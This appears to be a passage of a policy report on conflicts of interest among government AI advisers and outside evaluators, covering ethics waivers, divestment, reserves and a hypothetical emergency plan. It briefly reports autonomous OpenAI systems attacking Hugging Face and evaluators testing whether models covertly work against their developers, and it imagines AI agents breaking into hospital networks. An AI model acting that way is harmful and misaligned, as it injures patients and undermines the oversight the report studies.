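Federal regulations allow an agency to compare a holding with the person's other assets, but a small percentage of a large fortune is still a lot of money. NPR described Sacks as a billionaire. If his investments totaled $1 billion, 3.8% of them would be $38 million, almost four times Slaoui's GlaxoSmithKline holding. A policy that raised the value of those stakes by 10% would earn him $3.8 million. Comparing a holding with the person's other assets has some merit, since a billionaire may care less about $3.8 million than most people would, but it makes waivers easiest to get for the richest officials. The public could not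 check the percentage. When Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics for the total in May 2025, she noted that Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public.

The passage of the waiver quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar* covers only matters "of general applicability", such as a rule for all crypto companies, although the article calls the waiver "blanket". Under that wording, Sacks could not have advised on a contract with a company he partly owned, or on an investigation of one. This limit could matter a great deal in an emergency, because the waiver would not cover an order to shut down one developer's model.

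The role of the Office of Government Ethics is disputed. Sacks said on his podcast that the office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments, which is a little odd because an official with no conflicts doesn't need a waiver. Warrington wrote in the crypto waiver that he had consulted the office but that the decision belonged to the White House. Warren could not tell whether the office had supported the waiver. Trump had fired the office's director a month before it was issued.

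### Did he keep too much?

The AI holdings drew more criticism than the crypto ones. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by NPR's Bobby Allyn, reports more than 400 investments and quotes Kathleen Clark, an ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis. Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon granted in advance. In a broadcast by Allyn (2025), she also said they gave Sacks "carte blanche" to influence AI policy.

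Clark is too harsh about the crypto waiver, which at least named the remaining holdings and explained why Warrington thought they were acceptable. HHS never voluntarily published that much about Slaoui's shares. Clark's concern about independence is more persuasive, because Warrington worked for the president who had picked Sacks. Section 208 creates this problem by leaving the decision to the official responsible for the appointment.

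The count of 400 investments is hard to interpret. Most new software companies use AI in some way, so "ties to AI" could describe nearly everything a venture capital firm owns. The count also doesn't show how much the investments were worth. If Sacks's share of each was worth $100,000, each would be only 0.01% of a $1 billion fortune, but together they would be worth $40 million. The total matters much more than the size of any one stake because a national AI policy can affect most of them at once.

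Sacks replied that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of investments and that the job had cost him money. Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* reports that he pointed to his sales of xAI and Groq, and that by selling he missed large gains. Groq had just announced a licensing deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. The sales are good evidence that he did not take the job mainly to get rich, but they have no bearing on the holdings he kept. Unlike Slaoui, he apparently did not have to donate gains on those. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists the crypto company BitGo among Craft's investments and reports that Craft exited it in 2026.

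Several of Sacks's policies benefited AI investors. He helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. The Revolving Door Project credits him with negotiating a May 2025 deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips, and says he held an investment in the company that builds Nvidia's chips. The White House did not post the AI memo until June, but Sacks may have received permission to work on AI before then.

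None of this shows that money changed Sacks's advice. Venture capitalists tend to dislike regulation, and he would probably have wanted weaker state laws even if he had sold all his investments. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of the order, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", not the conflicts. That is a complaint about bias, which neither a waiver nor selling the investments would fix.

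Bannon also feared that Sacks and his allies would push for a bailout if AI investments collapsed. In 2023 Sacks had been among the loudest supporters of a rescue for Silicon Valley Bank, and the government then protected $175 billion of deposits. Sacks wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", but a few weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. In a collapse, officials would have to decide on a rescue within days, and the decision could affect most of Craft's portfolio. No collapse happened during his time in the job, so it is unknown how he or the White House would have handled one.

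### The count of 130 days

Sacks's status depended on the government's expecting him to work at most 130 days in a year. In September 2025 eight members of Congress, led by Warren, asked him how many days he had worked. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), calculates when he would have reached the limit if he had worked every calendar day or every business day since January 20. The third row below applies the same method to his own plan of spending half his time in Washington:

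| Working pattern | Days worked by September 17, 2025 | 130th day |
|---|---|---|
| Every calendar day | 241 | May 29, 2025 |
| Every business day | 167 | July 25, 2025 |
| Half of all business days | About 84 | Early February 2026 |

Under the half-time plan, Sacks would have worked about 125 days in his first year, five days under the limit. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it, and the White House said it counted only the days when he did his government job.

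The dispute is about the days Sacks spent outside Washington. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, any day counts if the person is paid for it or does more than trivial government work. A few long phone calls from California about crypto legislation would use up a day. The lawmakers therefore asked whether he had taken meetings or answered official emails outside Washington, and who in the White House was keeping count. They wanted answers by October 1. Neither Sacks nor the White House appears to have published a list of the days he worked.

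Going over 130 days would not automatically have changed Sacks's status that year. But the White House would have needed a new good-faith estimate for the next year, and one official had reportedly said that he had "no intention of leaving". The lawmakers were right that the day count was important, because a regular employee could not have taken money from Craft for government work.

Sacks left in March 2026, 14 months after he started. AI Directory's *David Sacks leaves White House AI crypto role after SGE limit* reports that he said he was no longer a special government employee, and links his departure to the 130-day limit for such employees. If he worked only 130 days in those 14 months, he averaged about two days a week, which seems low for someone with so much influence over policy. He may instead have meant 130 days within one 365-day period.

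### After the White House job

Sacks moved straight to co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations for the president. By the Revolving Door Project's count, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

The move may have made Sacks's conflicts easier to waive. The council is a federal advisory committee, so if he serves on it as a special government employee, he can qualify for a waiver under the looser balancing test, which Warrington could not use for the White House job. If he serves in some other capacity, section 208 may not apply to him. The council advises and does not run programs, which is the usual reason for treating its members less strictly.

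Sacks's influence did not end with his job. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person carrying on his approach inside the White House. When the government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, Sacks was one of the people competing to influence the decision, according to Transformer, and he publicly defended the order. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an AI emergency. By then he had left the White House post for which Warrington wrote the waivers, and they did not cover advice from a well-connected former official.

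### Collin Burns and the testing center

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run its AI testing center. He lasted four days, although as far as anyone knows he had much less money at stake than Sacks.

Burns, a new AI official, started on Monday, April 20, 2026, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a *Washington Post* account based on anonymous sources. Two people said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and one of them said that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

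The Commerce Department gave no reason for replacing Burns. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, a scientist who had worked in the first Trump administration. In the *Post*'s more detailed account, Burns had already started the job, but in both accounts the department chose him and then replaced him.

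Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the government at the time. It had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* puts the *Post*'s explanation more bluntly, saying the White House removed Burns after realizing where he had worked.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, posted that Burns had "given up" valuable shares in the company and relocated to take the job. Slashdot also reports the claim about the shares. Ball, who called Burns's removal "a dumb but predictable own goal", may well have known the facts, but Burns does not appear to have confirmed them, and no public disclosure report seems to have come out. "Given up" is also ambiguous. Burns might have sold vested shares at a fair price, which would have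 removed his conflict at little immediate cost, or he might have lost unvested shares simply because he resigned, which could have been very expensive.

If Ball was right, Burns gave up his financial stake, as Slaoui's critics had wanted Slaoui to do, but still lost the job. Nobody appears to have accused him of having a financial conflict. The White House seems to have objected to the company he came from, and divesting could not change where he had worked.

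The White House could reasonably worry that a director who had just left Anthropic might go easy on the company when the center tested its models, or might appear to. But ethics rules already address this. Under the impartiality regulation that applied to Paulson, officials normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year unless the agency authorizes them to take part. Burns could have left Anthropic's tests to a deputy. That would have been a handicap for the head of a small center, but a much smaller one than having no permanent director, as the center has not had one since Fall resigned in July.

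Sacks kept hundreds of investments and stayed for 14 months, while Burns reportedly gave up his stock and lost his post within a week. Two cases are too few to establish that the administration tolerated investments in AI but penalized people for a former job, and the two men differ in other ways. Trump picked Sacks himself, whereas parts of the White House apparently didn't know about Burns's appointment. The likely effect on other researchers is clearer, because anyone thinking of leaving a frontier developer for government now has to consider that they could sell their shares, then lose the job over politics and be unable to get the shares back.

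### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it and that it will report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, writes that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, heads it alongside Clayton.

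The other named members include:

- the vice president, the defense secretary and the Treasury secretary
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management
- David Sacks

Trump directed the group to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and to report within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should be responsible for. It will consult AI companies along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. A week before the announcement, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

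The White House does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules for the task force. Most of its members don't need special rules, because they are full-time officials who file public financial reports and fall under section 208. The vice president is an exception, because Congress excluded the president and vice president from that section.

Several task force members come from the technology business, mostly from its financial side. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, and Vice President JD Vance worked in venture capital before entering politics. Michael was a senior executive at Uber. None of the named members is known for building frontier models. The task force will therefore have to get technical knowledge from the government's own testers or from AI companies, whose staff have no ethics duties to the government when it consults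 them.

Sacks's position is the hardest to judge. He returned to AI policy about seven months after leaving his White House job, and his obligations again depend on his legal status, this time on the task force. If he is a special government employee again, he needs a waiver or a new exemption for anything that affects his investments, and his working days on the task force count toward the 130-day limit. If he is an outside adviser, he may not need a waiver or an exemption.

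It is also uncertain whether section 208 applies to the report itself. Advice on rules for frontier developers would probably count as a particular matter, while a very general discussion of AI's effect on the economy would not. If Trump asked the task force whether to suspend one company's model, that would clearly count. The task force has no stated emergency role, but its members would be obvious people to consult on such a decision.

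### Elon Musk and the Army's technology executives

In the same week, Hegseth announced another panel, on the future of warfare, and put Elon Musk on it. Political Wire's *Elon Musk and His Conflicts of Interest Are Back* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as saying that Musk brought "a raft of potential new conflicts of interest". SpaceX, which he runs, is a major Pentagon contractor and has built frontier AI models since it took over his company xAI. A recommendation to buy more satellites or more AI would therefore help him.

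Musk had already worked for the administration in 2025 as a special government employee in charge of cost-cutting. The White House said he would excuse himself if he encountered a conflict of interest. This form of recusal lets the person with the conflict decide when one exists. A panel that studies broad questions may be the safest place for someone like Musk, provided it stays away from particular purchases. That limit could be hard to keep, since few companies can launch large satellites or train frontier models, and advice to buy more launches or models would often amount to advice to buy from SpaceX.

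The US Army had tried a more limited arrangement. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab

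The executives kept their company jobs and agreed to serve about 120 hours a year. Critics noted that Palantir already had large Army contracts. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing looked bad, although officials must have been negotiating that contract long before Weil joined the Army. The Army said the officers would neither work on projects that could benefit their employers nor pass information to them.

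The law already required much of this. Federal law generally treats reserve officers as special government employees while they are on duty for training, so Sankar could not legally advise the Army on a Palantir contract while on duty, even if he owned no Palantir shares. It is less clear whether he could give general advice, such as telling the Army to buy more commercial software. That would help Palantir along with many other companies, and it is the sort of advice the Army recruited him to give.

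One advantage of a reserve unit in an emergency is that the Army already knows who these people are and where they work. The dormant executive reserve under the Defense Production Act was meant to offer the same advantage. But 15 days a year is far too little time to run a response, and the executives' jobs would become a bigger problem in a longer call-up.

### Ian Hogarth and the UK taskforce

The UK handled a similar recruit through a sale of investments that conflicted with his new role. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth was a partner at the venture capital firm Plural and had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic. This was an obvious conflict because the taskforce would examine the safety of models from Anthropic and its rivals.

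The government said Hogarth had agreed to several safeguards, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safer. The taskforce was most likely to test or buy products from these companies. He could keep stakes in businesses that only used other companies' models.

Much like Hogarth, Sacks sold shares in major developers and kept stakes in many smaller companies. This arrangement suited Hogarth's job much better, because a body that tests models has little effect on a start-up that uses AI to schedule deliveries. Sacks worked on state laws, chip exports and national strategy, which could affect almost any technology company.

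Hogarth also had strong views, which selling his investments could not change. Two months before his appointment, he argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow down the race to build what he called "God-like AI". People who thought the danger was exaggerated could have called him biased toward caution. The government presumably saw his views as a qualification, and ministers kept the power to decide how to act on the taskforce's findings. If he sold Anthropic shares in 2023, he missed most of the company's later growth, so selling may have cost him far more than he or the government expected.

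### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has to manage possible conflicts of interest among the 40 experts on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly agreed to create the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to regulate.

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, which stops one company or country from dominating the panel. These rules work for a scientific review, where the other 39 members can offset one member's bias and the panel has months to argue about the evidence. They would not help much in an emergency, when a government may be relying on two or three people.

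The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. American diplomats called the panel an overreach and said the UN should not dictate AI governance. Stricter disclosure by the members would not have answered that objection, because it is about who should have authority over AI.

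## Which arrangements let governments use insiders while limiting conflicts?

In an AI emergency, officials might have only a day to deal with an insider's conflict of interest. A good safeguard would take effect quickly, remove most of the conflict and let the government keep the person's expertise. The simplest safeguards each fail to do one of these things. Selling shares can take months, a waiver leaves the conflict in place, and recusal deprives the government of the advice it wanted.

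### Selling without an immediate tax bill

Section 1043 of the federal tax code makes selling less painful by letting some officials postpone capital gains tax:

1. Before selling, the official asks for a certificate of divestiture through the agency's ethics office.
2. The Office of Government Ethics issues the certificate if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict-of-interest rules.
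3. The official sells, and within 60 days puts the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds.
4. The official pays tax on the original gain only when selling those new investments.

Someone selling $5 million of shares that cost them almost nothing would otherwise owe about $1.19 million in tax, at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Deferring that tax is a cheap way to get rid of a conflict, because the government loses only the use of the money for a while, which costs it about $48,000 a year at 4% interest.

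The law covers regular employees, their spouses and their dependent children, but not special government employees or contractors, who are the people an agency is most likely to bring in during an emergency. Congress could extend the deferral to experts recruited for an emergency, perhaps on condition that they don't buy the shares back for a year.

The deferral also covers only capital gains. When staff shares vest, or when someone exercises most kinds of stock option, the income usually counts as pay, so the tax on it can't be deferred.

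Officials are unlikely to be able to sell shares in private AI companies in time. Some private companies let staff sell shares at organized sales, but these can be many months apart. The developer could buy the shares, but it would then be setting the price for an official who might soon help regulate it. Using the price from a recent sale to outside investors would be fairer.

Unvested equity is a harder problem, because the person can't sell it at all. A developer could let it vest early, but under federal ethics rules, an official who gets a special payment of more than $10,000 from an employer before joining the government must normally stay out of matters involving that employer for two years. The rule exempts payments under an established compensation program, so developers could adopt a standing policy now for all staff who leave for public service, instead of improvising one for a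 particular person during a crisis.

### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, an independent manager trades the official's investments without telling the official what the trust owns. The Office of Government Ethics has to approve the trust, and approval takes far longer than a day.

A blind trust isn't blind at first, because an adviser who puts $5 million of a developer's shares into one still knows they are there. Section 208 keeps applying to those shares until the trust's manager reports that they have been disposed of or are worth less than $1,000. The shares must also be free of restrictions on sale unless the ethics office makes an exception, which makes it hard to put private or locked-up stock in a trust.

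Blind trusts make sense for a rich official with many investments who will serve for years. If the official has one large holding in an AI developer, a blind trust removes the conflict only once the trustee sells that holding, so selling it directly is faster.

### Narrow waivers and a better donation clause

An appointing official can sign a waiver within hours if lawyers have already drafted it. A narrow waiver would name each company, give the dollar value of the holding (Sacks's crypto waiver gave only percentages), list what the person may and may not work on, and expire after a couple of weeks. The agency would publish it within days.

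Waivers work best for small holdings that the owner can't sell quickly. Suppose a researcher has $50,000 of stock in a privately held developer. Section 208 applies even to a stake this small, because the exemption for small stakes covers only public companies. A 20% fall would cost the researcher $10,000, which an official could reasonably call insubstantial. The same fall on $5 million of stock would be a $1 million loss, which an official couldn't honestly call insubstantial unless the owner was extraordinarily rich.

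A donation clause like Slaoui's lets the adviser keep the shares but give away some of the gains. The 2020 version would need several repairs:

- a formula with worked examples, including one in which the index falls
- payment within 60 days of leaving
- comparison with the whole stock market instead of the adviser's own industry
- a second calculation a year after the adviser leaves
- coverage of options, unvested shares, and stakes in the company's rivals and large investors
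- publication of the final calculation and the receipt

Even the repaired clause doesn't address losses, which are the bigger worry in an AI emergency. The adviser who would lose $1 million if the government suspended their company's model has the same reason to oppose a suspension with or without the clause. The government could promise to cover the loss, but taxpayers would then be insuring an official's shares against losses that the official's own advice could cause. A bank could take on both the gains and the losses through a swap, but lock-up agreements usually forbid that.

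The clause also doesn't satisfy section 208 by itself, so a federal employee would still need a waiver. At best, the clause is an extra condition for someone who already qualifies for a waiver.

### A second expert on every recommendation

Letting an insider advise while an official decides helps only if the official can tell good advice from bad. A stronger arrangement would require a second expert, with no stake in any affected company, to write a recommendation before seeing the insider's. An official who followed the insider's recommendation over the second expert's would have to explain why in writing.

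This would give officials the kind of direct comparison that helped people discount biased advice in Cain and colleagues' experiments.

Consulting a second expert takes a few hours and keeps the insider's knowledge. It fails when the second expert knows too little to disagree or belongs to the same small circle as the first. The government should also choose the second expert itself. In the case of Fable's jailbreak, the developer made that choice.

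### Limits on going back

An adviser who expects to return to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Federal law restricts how former officials can lobby or represent others before the government, but mostly doesn't stop them from working for a company they dealt with in office.

A contract could also bar insiders from returning to their employer for a year. But that might cost a researcher who earns $2 million a year the full $2 million, and few people would accept that in return for three weeks of service. A ban that grows with the length of service would be more realistic. For example, anyone who serves up to a month could be barred for three months, with the government paying them a salary during the ban. This would weaken the incentive to favor the employer but not end it, because the job could still be there after three months.

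### An AI reserve, secondments and permanent staff

Most of the delay in bringing in an expert comes from checks that an agency could do beforehand. The agency could keep a reserve of perhaps 60 people, including academics, security researchers and former staff of frontier developers. Each member would get a security clearance and declare their interests on joining, then update the declaration every three months. For each member, ethics lawyers would keep a short list of companies that person must avoid.

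The government could appoint the members as special government employees. Ten days of training a year would leave 120 days for an emergency. At $1,500 a day per member, the training would cost $900,000 for the whole group.

The Defense Production Act already provides for a reserve of executives, but the last one seems to have become inactive, and an AI reserve could easily do the same. Its members' knowledge would also become outdated much faster. Someone who left an AI developer two years ago may know little about its current models, so the reserve would have to keep recruiting people who left recently. Those people are the most likely to still own shares, which is another reason to let them defer the tax on selling them.

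Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to the government, are less suitable for people from frontier developers. A Defense Department exchange program allows companies to keep paying the staff they lend, but section 208 still applies to those staff and treats their employer's interests as their own. An engineer on loan from OpenAI therefore couldn't normally advise on an order against OpenAI or a close rival. Secondments from universities cause far fewer problems. It might also help to lend government scientists to developers for a few months to learn how the systems work, although friendships and job offers from the developers could create new conflicts.

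Permanent staff could start most quickly, since they would already be in place and would have sold anything that conflicts with their work. Paying 50 specialists $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, about what Anthropic took in every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Many of them could earn much more at a developer, but $1 million might be enough for people who want to do the work. They would lack detailed knowledge of unreleased models unless the government also got regular access to them.

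### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could supply some of that knowledge without owning shares in the developer. Frontier developers began to let them work on site in the fall of 2026, after autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

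Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to get "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six of its staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

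OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The pilot that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 is narrower. It involves Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, and each has its own terms. The first two have published a good deal about theirs:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
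| Task | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
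| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's publication terms.

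METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Her description of the pilot seems fair to me, and Transluce also describes its access as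 not comparable to an employee's.

The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is the most worrying term for an emergency, because the dangerous model might be one that nobody outside the company has used. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms it has published include no explicit right to take an urgent warning to the government.

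### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits these standards poorly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the people running the partnership would have good reason to avoid a damning report. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better and says neither exists yet.

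Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Turning down this money removes the most obvious conflict but not the personal ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

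In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He says METR staff would probably fail the independence test for accountants, and he quotes METR's statement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also points out that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time. The second objection is more serious. A small field will always have friendships and marriages across companies, and an agency can assign staff to avoid them, but disclosure won't fix the conflict facing an evaluator who can lose access by annoying the company.

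Goodfire has a different sort of tie. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire said no. Turning down that much money is decent evidence of independence, though Goodfire may hope for another offer.

A small levy on AI developers would fund evaluators without developers paying them directly. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its third-quarter revenue. If a public body collected the money and chose the evaluators, a developer couldn't cut the funding of an evaluator it disliked.

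### What the SAFE AI Act would change

In a letter published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition says voluntary access reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The groups want Congress to require independent audits.

The SAFE AI Act would move in that direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bill's outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

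If the evaluators were federal employees, section 208 would cover them, taxpayers would presumably pay them, and a developer couldn't dismiss them. These are large advantages over the voluntary pilots. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't start until around July 2028.

Anthropic has pitched a weaker draft bill of its own. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the money did not depend on the results. That rule would stop developers from paying for favorable results, but an evaluator who wanted the contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of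 finishing their assessment, which is far too slow for an emergency.

The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence. If she is right, an evaluator's verdict in an emergency will be an expert opinion, not much like a financial audit, so officials should want to hear from more than one evaluator.

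### Do strict rules drive people away?

People who oppose strict rules have a decent case, based on Slaoui's refusal to sell his shares and the expertise that FDA committees lost in Cooper and Riskind's study. AI staff may have far more to lose than a vaccine professor. A White House official told Curi that AI companies have the most expertise, which is probably true of their own models.

The opposing worry is that an exemption for one irreplaceable person becomes the normal way to hire, as also happened with the company-paid executives who stayed on in Washington after the Korean War.

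I think the first group is right about rules that exclude people because of their past employers, but mostly wrong about rules that require them to sell their holdings. A ban on former developer staff would deprive the government of knowledge it can't easily get elsewhere. A duty to sell costs the person money, but the government can reduce that cost with tax deferral and better pay. Some people will still refuse, and it's hard to know how many because nobody has tried this with a large group of AI researchers.

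To keep conflict-of-interest exemptions from becoming routine, an agency could have each one expire after 14 days unless a senior official signed it again and described the search for someone without a conflict. The agency could also publish how many it had granted.

| Arrangement | Speed in an emergency | Conflict removed | Expertise kept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with deferred tax | Days to months | Nearly all of the financial conflict | High, if the person agrees | Excludes temporary staff; private shares may not sell |
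| Blind trust | Weeks or more | Little until the manager sells | High | The official knows what went in |
| Narrow published waiver | Hours, if drafted | None, though it limits the person's role | High | Hard to justify for large holdings |
| Repaired donation clause | Hours, if drafted | Some of the incentive to seek gains | High | Leaves the fear of losses |
| Second expert and separate decision-maker | Hours | None, but it makes bias easier to catch | High | The second expert may know too little |
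| Limits on return | Immediate, if agreed | Some of the incentive to please an employer | Medium | Deters people from short service |
| Cleared reserve | Hours | Most, if members have sold | Medium to high | Knowledge goes stale |
| Secondment | Days | Little for company staff; more for academics | Medium | The employer's interests still count |
| Better-paid permanent staff | Immediate | Most | Medium | Less knowledge of unreleased models |
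| Evaluators inside companies | Immediate, if they may talk | Most, if the company doesn't pay them | High | The company may control their access |

The best combination is probably a well-paid core staff, a reserve whose members have already sold their shares, and evaluators with a legal right to talk to the government. Waivers would then cover only the small conflicts that remain.

### A 72-hour emergency

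In a hypothetical emergency, a hospital group reports at 6 p.m. on a Friday that AI agents have broken into its network and locked patient records. The agents run on developer A's newest model. Two more hospital groups report the same thing by 8 p.m. Nobody knows whether criminals are directing the agents or the model is acting on its own. Developer A says it can block the behavior by Monday and warns that a full shutdown would cut off thousands of customers, including other hospitals.

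The government can call on three people who know the model or could learn it quickly. The first is an engineer at developer A who owns $5 million of its stock. The second left A eight months ago, joined the reserve, and sold all her shares. The third is a government scientist who has never worked at A.

The engineer should continue to represent A rather than take a government role, which would add only a conflict of interest. As A's representative, he can tell officials everything he knows, and lying to them about it is a federal crime.

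The former employee is much more useful as an adviser. Because she has no shares and no agreement to return, section 208 shouldn't stop her. She would still need an authorization under the impartiality rule on recent employers, like the one Henry Paulson received in 2008, but an official could sign it within an hour.

| Hours | What happens | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A duty officer at the government's testing center confirms the reports and calls developer A. One senior official takes charge of the decision. | Round-the-clock contacts, and a law or order naming the decision-maker and a deputy |
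| 3–6 | Developer A preserves its logs. Its engineers and the evaluators in its offices brief the government separately. | Power to demand logs, and evaluators' right to speak without the company's permission |
| 6–9 | An ethics lawyer checks the reserve list. The former employee and two others confirm that their declarations are current, and the official signs her authorization. | Cleared experts, recent declarations, and draft authorizations |
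| 9–16 | Government scientists reproduce the attack on a secure copy of the model. | Secure computers and access to the model |
| 16–18 | The former employee and the government scientist write separate recommendations. The official orders A to turn off the model's agent features for 54 hours but leaves ordinary chat running. | A standard form for advice, and legal power to order a partial shutdown |
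| 18–48 | Developer A builds its fix. The scientists and evaluators try to break it. | Agreed tests for putting a model back into use |
| 48–60 | Both experts write again, and the official questions A about anything they disagree on. | A record of who advised what |
| 60–72 | The official restores the features, extends the order or shuts the whole model down. The agency publishes the advisers' names, interests and authorizations. | A publication rule that delays only details useful to attackers |

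The decision at hour 18 is deliberately limited to a temporary order that expires at hour 72. This costs developer A much less than a full shutdown would, so the experts have less at stake when they give their first, hurried advice. If the attacks continued through another route, the official could shut the model down immediately.

Several of these things don't exist in the United States yet. The White House's Super Intelligence Force could take charge, but nobody has given it that job. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". That would help provide the legal power, but not someone to advise on when to use it.

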